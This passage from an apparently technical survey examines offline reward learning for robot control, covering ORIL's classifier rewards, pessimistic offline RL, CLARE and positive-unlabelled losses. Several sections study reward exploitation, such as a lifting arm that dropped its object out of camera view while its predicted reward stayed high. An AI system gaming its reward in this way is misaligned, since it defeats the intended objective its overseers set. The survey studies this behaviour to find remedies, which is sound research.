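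The demonstrations were also unusually well matched to the unlabelled data, since they were a random sample of the successes in the same archive. The same agents produced both, with the same camera and lighting. A classifier trained on them therefore has fewer incidental cues for telling the two sets apart than one that compares a person's demonstrations with a robot's old logs. Żołna and colleagues note that in practice an expert would collect the demonstrations, which would make the classifier's task harder by adding such cues.

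The ORIL experiments also used nine tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control problems, in which the agent observes joint angles and velocities instead of images. These datasets were smaller, with 40 to 3,000 episodes. An episode counted as a success if its return was in the top fifth for the task, and one in ten of the successes became demonstrations. Each task had between 1 and 53 demonstrations, and six of the nine had fewer than ten.

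### Results on the arm

Żołna and colleagues trained each method for a million updates with three random seeds and averaged the return over the second half of training. The returns in the table use the simulator's true reward, which is 1 for each step at which the task is solved, so a policy that fooled the classifier would score badly.

| Method | Box | Insertion | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
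| Cloning all episodes | 158 | 146 | 103 | 210 |
| Cloning the demonstrations | 180 | 139 | 181 | 129 |
| CRR with flat rewards | 302 | 100 | 58 | 208 |
| CRR with a classifier, generic regularisation only | 303 | 241 | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL | 305 | 260 | 214 | 257 |
| CRR with true rewards | 325 | 302 | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beats the better of the two cloned policies on all four tasks, by 18% on Slide and by 78% on Insertion. Żołna and colleagues describe it as closely approaching the result with true rewards. That is fair for Box, where it reaches 94% of the true-reward score, but less so for Slide, where it reaches 69%. The policy learner is the same with learned and true rewards, so the 98-point gap on Slide comes mostly from having to learn the reward.

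"Generic regularisation" means augmentation and the data split, without positive-unlabelled learning. It does nearly as well as full ORIL on Box, but on Slide it scores 173, no better than the 181 from cloning the demonstrations. Replacing positive-unlabelled learning with TRAIL gives slightly higher scores than ORIL on Insertion and Slide, but a much lower score on Stack Banana (178). None of these comparisons separates augmentation from the split, so the table doesn't show how much each contributes.

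*Flat rewards* assign 1 to every demonstration state and 0 to every unlabelled state, without using a classifier. A network that had memorised both datasets and minimised the cross-entropy loss would give the same scores, so Żołna and colleagues treat this method as a stand-in for a fully overfitted classifier. Two successful insertions may look almost the same but get different rewards, because each gets 1 per step if it was randomly drawn as a demonstration and 0 otherwise.

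On Slide, a policy trained with flat rewards scores 58, well below both forms of cloning. A policy that only copies stored actions can therefore still do badly if the reward leads the critic to rate the wrong ones highly. Staying close to the data protects against errors outside the data, but not against errors in the rewards assigned to it.

It is odd, then, that flat rewards do so well on Box. A plausible reason is that the critic, also a network, has to give similar values to similar states. If a state resembles many with a reward of 1 and many with a reward of 0, its value ends up in between, which is roughly what a well-regularised classifier would give. Perhaps this smoothing is enough for an easy task like Box.

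The same group found a similar pattern in a companion paper. Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020), in *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, trained the reward model separately from the policy, so their version of ORIL has a frozen classifier in the strict sense. It improved significantly on cloning across the same four kinds of arm task, while flat rewards worked on Box and did worse than cloning on Insertion and Slide. They also checked their classifiers against a small set of episodes labelled with the simulator's true rewards, and found that some with poor scores still led to useful policies. (They did use those labelled episodes to choose among reward models, which is help that a user with only demonstrations wouldn't have.)

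### Fewer demonstrations and worse data

ORIL clearly beats cloning on five of the nine control tasks, roughly ties with cloning all the data on three, and loses on one, peg insertion. The stored episodes for these tasks were fairly good, so copying everything was already a decent strategy.

Żołna and colleagues therefore made the data worse. For four of the tasks, they doubled the dataset by adding episodes from low-performing policies and kept the demonstrations unchanged. On Walker Walk, ORIL's return rose 1%, from 829 to 836, while the return from cloning all the data fell 37%, from 396 to 248. On Finger Turn Hard, ORIL gained 10% and cloning lost 20%. But ORIL did worse on the other two tasks. It lost 13% on Fish Swim, where cloning lost 23%, and 27% on Humanoid Run, where cloning lost 26%.

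The researchers credit CRR's filter, which can discard the bad actions. The classifier may also contribute, because adding failures to the unlabelled data lowers the share of false negatives and so gives the classifier a cleaner contrast to learn.

On the control tasks, they also raised the share of successes used as demonstrations from 10% to 25%, and then to all of them. This helped the policy that cloned the demonstrations, but it still trailed ORIL, whose performance barely changed. On the insertion task, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 189, ORIL improved as the number of unlabelled episodes grew.

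This is evidence that the classifier generalises within the archive its training data came from. With very few demonstrations, it can recognise good behaviour in other episodes from that archive, half of which were not in its training set.

### The adversarial run that scored near zero

Żołna and colleagues also tried an off-policy version of GAIL, the adversarial method from the last section, on the stored data. They report only that its final returns with a learned reward were close to zero, which they say suggests that the policy needs to be updated with an algorithm designed for offline learning.

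GAIL normally collects the policy's latest episodes and uses them as negatives. Offline there are no such episodes, so the negatives have to come from the archive, as in ORIL, and there is no adversarial loop. The result is therefore not evidence against updated classifiers. The main remaining difference between the two methods is the policy learner. This version of GAIL used D4PG, an actor-critic method that trains the policy to output whichever action the critic rates highest, whether or not that action appears in the data.

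D4PG can fail offline even when the reward is perfect. Wang and colleagues found that, with true rewards, it did about as well as the version of CRR with the yes-or-no filter on Walker Walk (939 against 936) and Finger Turn Hard (764 against 755). On Humanoid Run, D4PG scored 1 and CRR scored 412. The humanoid has many joints, so the data cover only a small part of what it could do, and the critic can overrate many actions that the data don't include.

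So was the learned reward to blame for the near-zero returns, or the policy learner? Konyushkova and colleagues ran the comparison that helps most here. They trained both CRR and D4PG on the four arm tasks, once with true rewards and once with a learned reward. With true rewards, D4PG reached reasonable scores on two tasks and low but non-zero ones on the others. With the learned reward it failed completely. CRR stayed close to its true-reward performance with the same learned reward. (They remark that D4PG with a simple classifier reward closely resembles offline GAIL.)

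On the two tasks where D4PG did reasonably well with true rewards, it failed with the learned reward, but CRR coped with that same reward. So neither D4PG nor the learned reward seems to be enough to cause failure by itself. The researchers suggest that CRR is more robust because it uses rewards only to train the critic, while its policy learns by something close to cloning. They offer this as an intuition and call for more investigation.

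This is the closest that the ORIL work comes to optimising a policy freely against a fixed reward, but the published comparison doesn't establish exploitation because it covers only performance on the task. Exploitation means that the learned reward goes up while the intended objective doesn't. To show that, someone would have to run the failed policies and score their new episodes with the classifier. The policies may have reached states that the classifier overrates. They may equally have learned actions whose high values existed only in the critic, and then scored badly on both the learned reward and the task when run. The classifier scored only stored states during training, so the largest errors seem more likely to be in the critic.

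### How ORIL fared in later comparisons

Later researchers have mostly used ORIL as a baseline, and it has performed less well in their tests. *Dual RL* (2023) gave each method a single demonstration and a large set of mixed data that contained further expert episodes. When the mix was mostly random data with 200 expert episodes, ORIL beat cloning everything on all four simulated locomotion tasks, though on Walker2d it scored only about 3, compared with the expert's 107. With 30 expert episodes, it lost on Ant, scoring 25 to cloning's 35. When medium-quality data replaced the random data, ORIL won on three of the four tasks with 200 expert episodes but scored 8 on Walker2d to cloning's 73. With 30, it was ahead only on HalfCheetah, by a small margin. On four tasks with a simulated hand, where the mixed data included human recordings, ORIL scored 2 or less, while cloning everything scored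 between 81 and 123. On two kitchen tasks, ORIL scored zero.

One demonstration is far fewer than the 161 or more that ORIL had for the arm tasks. *Dual RL* suggests that a related method also failed on the hand because classifiers overfit easily in problems with that many dimensions. If that's right, these failures come from a reward that is wrong on the stored data, the fault that flat rewards illustrate.

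The name "ORIL" in such comparisons doesn't always mean the 2020 algorithm, either. *CEIL* (2023) replaced CRR with TD3+BC, which trains the policy to favour actions to which the critic assigns high values and penalises it for departing from the stored actions. This change could matter a lot, given how much depended on the policy learner in the D4PG experiment. In *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), four ORIL variants did worse than the paper's own method, which uses a more elaborate classifier and weighted cloning. The four variants performed almost alike, although they differed in the form of the reward and in other ways.

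Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, criticise ORIL more directly for using a fixed reward. Their method uses stored data to estimate which states the current policy would visit, and keeps retraining the classifier with those estimates among its negatives. It beat ORIL on three locomotion tasks. On one of those tasks, they also tried leaving out each source of negatives in turn. Leaving out the original stored episodes, which don't change with the policy, hurt performance least. This is some evidence that negatives which change with the policy are useful even offline. But they kept the best policy from each run, which a user can't do without testing policies in the environment.

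Researchers still score stored data with a reward and then run offline reinforcement learning on it. *From Novelty to Imitation* (2025) also relabels the data, but computes the reward from the mismatch between two networks' outputs, without adversarial training.

### Whether ORIL is an example of failure to generalise

ORIL's results don't support citing it as a case where a reward trained on fixed data failed to generalise. Someone who worries about learned rewards might cite it that way, though little or no alignment writing seems to. The warning in Stanford's lecture, that a policy can exploit a classifier trained in advance, is general.

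On stored episodes, ORIL's classifier generalised well enough for ORIL to beat cloning on every arm task and most of the control tasks. Where ORIL or its variants did badly, as with flat rewards on Slide, the likely cause was overfitting to the training data, a more ordinary failure to generalise. The near-zero result involved a different policy learner, which can also fail with true rewards.

ORIL's success also does not show that its classifier would be safe to optimise freely. CRR trains the policy to choose among actions already taken in the stored data, not to seek the highest-scoring state it can reach. If no stored episode showed an arm waving in front of the camera, ORIL would produce the same results whether the classifier scored that waving 0.97 or 0.02.

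The missing experiment is to freeze ORIL's finished classifier, use it to reward an agent that can explore the simulated basket without a time limit, and record both the learned return and the true one. If the learned return rises while the true return stalls or falls, the classifier is exploitable. Xu and Denil ran an experiment of this kind with a similar robot, and its lifting arm dropped the object out of the camera's view while the predicted reward stayed high. But their reward network learned from labelled rewards, without ORIL's unlabelled negatives, so its failure doesn't establish whether ORIL's classifier would fail too.

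## The case for keeping the policy close to the data

ORIL could use a classifier that nobody had tested outside its archive because its policy learner kept the policy close to the archived data. Some researchers see this as a general remedy. In their view, a wrong reward does harm only where the policy can reach the errors. If training keeps the policy within the support of the stored data, an inflated score at a state outside that data is harmless, and nobody has to run a half-trained policy to find and correct the error. The reward can even be badly wrong, provided that staying close to the data rules out most bad behaviour.

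Training offline doesn't by itself keep the policy close to the data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, while offline learning can be unsafe because it can't check its extrapolations. Offline methods usually address this by assuming the worst about anything the data don't cover.

### How pessimism works

*Pessimism* means treating a lack of evidence about a state or action as a reason to avoid it. The most direct version changes the reward:

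$$r_{\text{pess}}(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here r̂ is the learned reward, u measures uncertainty about that state-action pair, and λ sets the weight given to uncertainty. In a small problem, u can be 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair appears in the data.

The three states from earlier have learned rewards of 0.9 in A (the goal), 0.1 in B (wandering) and 0.97 in C, which no episode visited. If A and B each occur 400 times, u is 0.05 for both. We set u to 1 for C. With λ at 0.5, a step in A is worth 0.875 and a step in C only 0.47, so the policy stays in A.

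Counting doesn't work for camera images, which rarely repeat. Researchers usually train several networks instead and estimate u from how much the networks disagree, or from the spread of outcomes they predict. This estimate can also fail, as it did for Xu and Denil's walker.

*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) changes the critic's loss instead of the reward. It adds a term that lowers the values of actions the current policy favours and raises the values of stored actions. These two effects roughly cancel for actions that are common in the data, but only the lowering applies to actions that no episode contains. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) note in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this amounts to optimising a modified reward, so CQL is closer to the formula above than it looks.

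The last option is to copy only stored actions and use the critic to choose among them, as ORIL does through CRR.

When pessimism lowers rewards or values, the effect spreads to earlier steps. Suppose a stored action takes the arm to a position from which no recorded episode continues. The critic's target for that action includes the low value of whatever comes next, so the policy learns to avoid the step that leads out of the data. Behaviour cloning fits each step separately, so it doesn't have this effect.

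### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested offline algorithms with wrong rewards. They replaced the true rewards in standard datasets for simulated robots with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents, using five algorithms on 15 locomotion datasets and 15 manipulation tasks.

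One of the robots was the hopper, which has a single leg and is meant to move forward as fast as possible without falling. Policies that learned from the wrong rewards often did much better than the behaviour in the data and better than a cloned policy. In some cases they beat policies that had learned from the true reward. They also stayed upright for longer, although a zero reward gives no incentive to stay upright and a negated reward gives an incentive to fall.

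Li and colleagues call the cause a *survival instinct*. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm, given a wrong reward r̃, approximately solves this problem:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi, \tilde r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le 0$$

The cost c is 1 for any state-action pair outside the support and 0 inside it, so the constraint means the policy must never leave the data. The wrong reward only affects which policy is chosen from those that satisfy the constraint. If all of those are nearly optimal for the true task, the choice hardly matters. The paper's term for this property of the data is *positive bias*.

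A gridworld in the same paper shows where such a bias can come from. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recording stopped when the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely, so the longest recordings are the successful ones. A pessimistic learner assigns the lowest possible value to whatever follows the end of a short recording. It therefore learns behaviour that the data cover for a long time, which leads to the key. It reached the key under all three wrong rewards, while behaviour cloning failed.

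The hopper data have the same property, because an episode ends when the robot falls. It probably also helped that, for the two robots that can fall, the researchers deleted the final transitions of failed episodes before training on wrong rewards. With those transitions included, negated rewards would make falling attractive, because a fall ends the losses. Without them, a fall leads outside the data, and pessimism makes it unattractive.

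The reward matters again when the data lack this bias. Every episode of HalfCheetah, the running task, lasts 1,000 steps, so an episode's length doesn't indicate its quality. Policies trained there with wrong rewards were mostly no better than the behaviour in the dataset. On a mixture of medium and expert running, performance fell as the rewards differed more from the true reward. Wrong rewards also did more harm on the hopper and walker datasets that combine many different policies, because a policy can stay within those data in many ways and only some of them are good.

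The ORIL arm data are more like HalfCheetah than Hopper. The insertion episodes all have the same length whether or not they succeed, so a policy can stay within the data and still fail. This fits with flat rewards performing poorly on Slide.

Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a routine control, to measure how much an offline result depends on the reward. The same control would be useful in reward learning. The flat rewards in ORIL's experiments are close to such a control, and they nearly matched ORIL on Box, so that task is weak evidence that the classifier learned anything useful.

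This robustness has a drawback. If a policy behaves well under a reversed reward because the data constrain it, a correct reward can't change its behaviour much either. The paper acknowledges that when the data are biased against what the user wants, even the right reward won't produce the right behaviour, and that relabelling the data doesn't easily remove a social bias recorded in them.

A medical example shows a benefit and a drawback of staying close to the data. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trains a controller offline from patients' own preferences. To simulate labelling mistakes, the researchers reversed the preference in a growing share of the labelled samples. Performance deteriorated significantly only when all the labels were reversed. They present this as a safety benefit, which it is if the treatment recorded in the data was sound. But the method is meant to let patients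 steer their treatment, and a controller that tolerates so many wrong labels may also respond weakly to what patients really want.

### Giving unlabelled data a reward of zero

Yu and colleagues use this tolerance deliberately. Only a small part of their data is labelled with true rewards. They give every unlabelled step a reward of zero, the lowest possible in their setup, and run ordinary offline reinforcement learning on all the data. They report that this can outperform methods that learn a reward model in simulated locomotion, navigation and manipulation.

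Their analysis bounds how far the learned policy can fall short. More data reduce sampling error, but false zeros add a bias equal to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\big[d_\beta(s,a) - d_\pi(s,a)\big]\,\big(1-f(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a)$$

where d_β and d_π are the visiting frequencies of the combined data and the learned policy, r is the true reward, and f is the share of a pair's occurrences that carry a label. The bias is large if the policy avoids pairs that are truly rewarding but mostly unlabelled.

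Suppose someone labels one episode in ten, chosen at random. Then f is 0.1 everywhere, and the average reward of every pair shrinks to a tenth of its true value. The ranking of policies doesn't change, so the false zeros do no harm, and the extra data help. Zeros also do little harm if the unlabelled data are poor, because the true rewards are then close to zero. Long tasks benefit most, since the sampling error grows with the square of the horizon and the bias grows only linearly. But if the unlabelled set isn't much larger than the labelled one, the bias can outweigh the gain. For such cases, the paper reweights the unlabelled steps towards those with high conservative values.

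ORIL's flat rewards did badly on Insertion and Slide, although they look similar to Yu and colleagues' method. This is probably partly because Yu and colleagues keep the labelled episodes' true rewards, which distinguish the moment of success from the approach to it. Flat rewards give 1 to every step of a demonstration, including the aimless first ones.

The other difference is that most of the successes in ORIL's archive had a reward of 0. A critic that averaged over similar successes would still rank them above failures, but a flexible critic can fit each frame's label separately.

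Driving data suggest a similar limit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) compared labelling the data with rewards of zero against using more informative rewards, for cars approaching a crossing where the pedestrian is hidden. Zero rewards were good enough in the simple scenarios, but the harder ones needed meaningful rewards. The choice of offline algorithm also mattered, and one of the three tended to learn aggressive driving.

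### Using the classifier as a weight

It is also possible to keep the classifier and drop the reward. In *discriminator-weighted cloning*, the policy copies the stored actions, but each one counts in proportion to a weight computed from the classifier's score:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_U}\big[w(s,a)\,(-\log \pi(a|s))\big]$$

One natural weight is D/(1 − D), where D is now a classifier that takes the action as well as the state as input. For an ideal classifier this equals p_E/p_U, so weighting by it turns an average over the unlabelled data into an average over the demonstrator's behaviour. A pair with a score of 0.75 gets a weight of 3, and one with a score of 0.25 gets a weight of 1/3. In effect, the policy clones a much larger set of demonstrations than the recorded one.

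This removes two of the causes of failure. There is no critic to overestimate unseen actions, and a wrong score at C has no effect because the loss contains no example from C. Errors on the stored data remain, such as those from memorised demonstrations.

Weighted cloning also lacks ORIL's critic. Suppose that in an unlabelled episode a robot recovers from a dropped block in a way no demonstrator ever needed. Weighted cloning gives those actions little weight because they don't resemble the demonstrations, but a critic could assign them a high value because success followed. Weighted cloning aims to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour and has no means of improving on it. That may be an acceptable limitation, since a more elaborate form of the method did better than four variants of ORIL in one of the comparisons described earlier.

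### CLARE and simulated experience

In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) build the caution into the reward. They use the term *reward extrapolation error* when a learned reward misleads the agent outside its data, an idea close to Xu and Denil's reward delusion. They list ORIL among the methods that may suffer from this error, but their experiments don't include ORIL.

CLARE first fits a *dynamics model*, a set of neural networks that predict the next state from the current state and action. The model can generate new episodes without touching the real environment. CLARE then alternates between two steps. It trains the policy inside the model on the current reward, and it adjusts the reward to lower

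$$L(r) = Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demos}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\beta\, r] + Z\,\psi(r)$$

The first term lowers the reward of the policy's current behaviour in the model. The next two raise the reward on the demonstrations and on stored pairs with a positive weight β. Z is a normalising constant, and ψ keeps the reward from growing without limit. If the policy finds a state like C inside the model and exploits its score, the next update lowers that score. Like adversarial imitation, CLARE corrects its reward on the policy's latest behaviour, but that behaviour is simulated.

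The weights β depend on how uncertain the model is about each state-action pair. If its uncertainty about a demonstrated pair exceeds a threshold, β is negative and exactly cancels the pair's contribution to the demonstration term. CLARE then spreads the lost weight evenly over all stored pairs below the threshold, including those from clumsy behaviour. The weighting therefore favours pairs the model predicts well, and the preference for good behaviour has to come from the demonstration term.

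For true rewards between −1 and 1, Yue and colleagues prove that the gap between the demonstrator's average reward per step and the policy's is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\rho^\pi}\big[D_{TV}(T,\hat T)\big] + 2D_{TV}(\hat\rho^\pi,\tilde\rho^E) + 2D_{TV}(\tilde\rho^E,\rho^E)$$

D_TV is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. T is the real dynamics and T̂ is the model's. The first term measures the model's error where the policy goes. The second measures how far the policy's simulated behaviour is from the recorded demonstrations, and the third measures how far those recordings are from the demonstrator's true behaviour. The bound explains why the policy should stay where the model is accurate, but it is very loose. When γ is 0.99, the first factor is 198. The gap can never exceed 2, so the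 bound guarantees nothing once the average model error is just over 1%.

The experiments are more persuasive. The table gives returns, averaged over seven seeds, on four locomotion tasks when the stored data were 5,000 expert steps and 5,000 random ones. The last column is the score of the expert data.

| Task | CLARE | Best other method | Cloning | Pessimistic values only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
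| Walker2d | 2,874 | 257 | 18 | −525 | 5,010 |
| Hopper | 1,892 | 524 | 110 | 1 | 3,603 |
| Ant | 1,960 | 1,000 | −428 | 114 | 5,173 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,114 | 124 | −87 | −11 | 10,749 |

Across three data mixtures, CLARE had the best score in 11 of 12 comparisons. It still fell well short of the expert with this little data, and needed up to 100,000 steps to match it. The "pessimistic values only" column is a baseline that runs a conservative offline algorithm inside an ordinary reward-learning loop. It failed almost everywhere, which suggests that a conservative critic doesn't make up for a reward learned without conservatism.

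Yue and colleagues also ran a kind of test that ORIL lacks. They used a finished reward to train a new agent in the real simulator, and report that the agent learned well and more steadily than with the true reward. This is direct evidence that a reward learned offline can remain useful under some optimisation by an agent free to explore, although they weren't trying to break the reward.

A learned model can replace interaction with the environment only where its predictions are right. A policy can exploit the model's errors just as it exploits a classifier's, so model-based methods also add penalties. For example, *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2025) subtracts an estimate of the model's error from each reward.

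Other recent work tries to avoid the model. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) recovers the reward through a Q-function, and notes that earlier methods with comparable guarantees had to learn a model. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) alternates between conservative Q-learning under the current reward and a reward update that makes the demonstrator's actions more likely under the resulting values. Pessimism then affects the inferred reward as well as the policy, since an action can look worse than the demonstrator's simply because it does not appear in the data.

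### Setting the penalty without the true reward

All of these methods have a setting for how cautious to be, and the data don't determine it. If we add a fourth state, G, to the earlier three, and G is slightly better than A but occurs only four times, then its u is 0.5. Its learned reward is 0.95. The penalty keeps the policy out of C only if λ is above about 0.07, and it lets the policy choose G only if λ is below about 0.11. We could find this range by trying a few values if we knew the true rewards, but with only the learned reward we see two poorly supported states with high scores and can't tell which one is the mistake.

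CLARE's uncertainty threshold has this problem. More caution helped in the test Yue and colleagues show, but the best setting varied between tasks, so they tune it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes as given how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behaviour. If these shortfalls are unknown, they become settings too. Larger values allow more candidate rewards, while smaller ones require the demonstrations to be closer to optimal.

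Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, ran into the same difficulty with a method that learns online but stays near a reference policy. They use Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, and train against the worst reward consistent with that correlation. This produces a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, weighted by √(1 − r²)/r. After searching over several values of r, they chose 0.3 for a traffic-control task and 0.9 for blood-glucose control, which makes the weight more than six times as large for traffic control.

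They chose r by the worst-case return, which doesn't require the true reward. They criticise Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method for choosing r with the true reward, which a real user wouldn't have. But each r defines a different set of possible rewards, and they acknowledge that it's unclear which worst case is the meaningful one. In their tests, their method had better worst-case returns than the earlier one and stayed competitive on the true reward.

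Liu and colleagues also found a practical weakness in the earlier method, which measures the policy's distance from the reference policy by training a classifier to tell their behaviour apart. The classifier got too few updates, so it underestimated the distance, and the policy still visited states the reference policy never reaches. Training the classifier more thoroughly reduced those visits significantly. The remedy for an unreliable classifier can therefore depend on another classifier, though this one at least keeps training on the policy's current behaviour.

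### Whether exploitation is a problem of online learning

Alex Turner's March 2024 LessWrong post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* disputes, among other things, that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximise reward. A commenter replied that most famous cases of reward exploitation come from the instability of online learning, while offline learning is surprisingly robust to a wrong reward. One example was the boat in the game CoastRunners, which circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. The commenter added that alignment researchers should have paid more attention to this difference between online and offline learning.

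Another participant replied that the robustness is real but not very interesting. If the data contain no attempts at anything new, the learner has no evidence that new behaviour is worthwhile and so won't choose it. People want AI systems to do new things, so they will build their most capable systems some other way. One response was that the hopper did do something new, because it learned to hop continuously from recordings in which it often fell. The critic agreed that this went slightly beyond the data but doubted that it would scale to the kind of novelty people want from AI.

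The critic's argument is stronger, and the commenter's dividing line is also slightly misplaced. D4PG failed offline with a learned reward that CRR could use, while the policies of Liu and colleagues learned online and did well as long as they stayed near a reference. Staying close to behaviour that someone has evidence about protects a policy, and offline algorithms ensure this closeness only if designed to.

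Staying close to the data also limits what the policy can achieve. A pessimistic policy can recombine good parts of different episodes, and it can repeat the demonstrator's best behaviour more consistently than the demonstrator did, but it can't use a technique that no episode contains. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) makes this limit explicit. It splits its bound on the policy's shortfall into a term from uncertainty about the reward, which better labels reduce, and a term that depends only on which transitions the archive contains, which labelling doesn't change.

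Raising that ceiling requires more varied data. But Li and colleagues found that variety also makes offline learning more sensitive to errors in the reward, because the policy has more ways to behave badly while staying within the data. A dataset varied enough to support a much better policy therefore also needs a more accurate reward.

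## The case for building a better fixed classifier

It may be possible to get a more accurate reward without running the policy. On this view, policies exploit frozen classifiers because the people who build the classifiers label successes as failures, supply inputs that reveal irrelevant details, or let a large network memorise a few recordings. These are ordinary supervised learning problems, and some have known remedies. Two results described earlier support this view. Tien and colleagues greatly improved their reaching policy by removing irrelevant inputs, and a reward that Yue and colleagues learned offline later trained a new agent well in the real simulator.

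Developers can also inspect a fixed reward before training a policy on it, use it to compare policies on one scale, and reuse it for another robot. If the classifier is updated during training, a score of 0.8 early on doesn't mean the same as a score of 0.8 later.

### Estimating the loss on failures that nobody has labelled

The ordinary loss treats every unlabelled episode as a failure. If someone had picked out the true failures, D_F, the classifier could minimise

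$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R(s)] + (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_F}[-\log(1-R(s))]$$

where η is the share of successes in the unlabelled data. *Positive-unlabelled learning* estimates the second term without D_F. It assumes that the unlabelled data are a mixture, in which a fraction η looks like the demonstrations and the rest are failures:

$$p_U(s) = \eta\,p_E(s) + (1-\eta)\,p_F(s)$$

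So (1 − η)p_F equals p_U − ηp_E, and the same subtraction works for averages. The loss becomes

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log R] + \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R)]$$

The middle term penalises high scores on all unlabelled states, including successes. The last term subtracts the part of that penalty that falls on successes, using the demonstrations to represent them.

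Suppose a block is near the slot for 80% of the steps in successful episodes and 20% of the steps in failures, and a quarter of the unlabelled episodes succeed (η = 0.25). The block is then near the slot in 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35% of unlabelled steps. A learner given only the 80%, the 35% and η can recover the 20% figure for failures without any labelled failures. It subtracts the contribution from successes, 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, from 0.35 and divides the
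remaining 0.15 by 0.75.

The score that minimises this loss is ηp_E/p_U, the probability that an unlabelled visit to the state comes from a success. In the example it is 0.57 near the slot and 0.08 away from it, while the ordinary classifier gives 0.70 and 0.24. Both kinds of score rise with p_E/p_U, so with unlimited data they rank states identically. However, the new score is about seven times as high near the slot as away from it, compared with three times for the ordinary classifier, and this difference matters when a policy adds up rewards over hundreds of steps.

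### Choosing η

The learner needs a value for η. In the ideal formula, a value that is too low shrinks every score by the same factor and leaves the best policy unchanged. A value that is too high does more damage. With η at 0.5, the example implies that failures are near the slot an impossible −10% of the time. The loss for that state is then 0.4(−log R) − 0.05(−log(1 − R)), which falls without limit as R approaches 1. Every state sufficiently typical of the demonstrations gets a score of 1, so the classifier can't tell the better ones apart.

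Real networks are sensitive to η being either too low or too high. Xu and Denil tried several values on their lifting task and tested the classifier on held-out successes and failures. It classified nearly everything as a failure when η was low and nearly everything as a success when η was high. A value of 0.5 gave correct classifications on both sets and produced the best policy. They found that the best value depends on the task and the number of demonstrations, and they chose it by search because they had no principled method.

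In ORIL, Żołna and colleagues set η to 0.5 for every task, although they put the success rate on the arm tasks at about 25% and counted only the top fifth of episodes as successes on the control tasks. Positive-unlabelled learning still raised the return on three of the four arm tasks and made almost no difference on Box. It may have helped despite the overestimated η because an overestimate drives the score to 1 in states that only successful episodes reach, and the simulator's reward is also 1 in many of those states.

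A fixed archive makes η easier to handle in one respect, because the share of successes in it is unknown but doesn't change. In adversarial imitation the share rises as the policy improves, so a constant η can't stay correct.

### Why flexible networks need a correction

The estimated loss on failures is a difference between two averages, so it can be negative even though the true loss can't. Suppose a network memorises the demonstrations, scores each of their frames at 0.999999, and gives every unlabelled frame 0. The average penalty is 0 on the unlabelled data and 13.8 on the demonstrations, so with η at 0.25 the estimated loss on failures is −3.5. As the demonstration scores get closer to 1, the estimate falls without limit. Training therefore favours memorisation, and the network rejects every unlabelled success.

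Xu and Denil use a correction from Kiryo and colleagues (2017), which replaces the difference with

$$\max\Big(-\beta,\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_U}[-\log(1-R)] - \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_E}[-\log(1-R)]\Big)$$

Here β is a small allowance for noise between training batches. If the estimate falls below −β, the algorithm takes a step that raises the estimate, which stops the network from rejecting the whole unlabelled set.

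In their experiments on the lifting task with labelled rewards, positive-unlabelled learning without the correction did about as well as plain reward learning, while the corrected version came close to training on true rewards. In the imitation version, the corrected classifier accepted held-out demonstrations throughout training, and accepted more of the policy's episodes as the policy improved. ORIL leaves the correction out and relies on augmentation and the data split to prevent memorisation.

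However, Xu and Denil's unlabelled data came from the agent as it trained, so their classifier was updated during training. Their results support the loss function, but they don't show that a frozen classifier trained with it would withstand optimisation.

### Penalising cues that appear before the task begins

Positive-unlabelled learning doesn't identify which features define success. If a lamp appears only in the demonstrations, the classifier can still use it to separate them from the unlabelled data as well as before. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) addresses this with TRAIL, which penalises a classifier for distinguishing the two sets by their opening frames.

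The version in ORIL minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}_E,\mathcal{D}_U) - \mathbb{I}\big[\bar R(\mathcal{D}'_E) > \bar R(\mathcal{D}'_U)\big]\;\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D}'_E,\mathcal{D}'_U)$$

where D′_E and D′_U contain the first ten frames of each episode and R̄ is the average score. If early demonstration frames score higher than early unlabelled frames, the second term switches on. It is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed, so training now makes the classifier worse at separating these frames. The term switches off once the difference in average scores disappears. (The 2019 version instead switches the penalty on when accuracy on the early frames is at least one half.)

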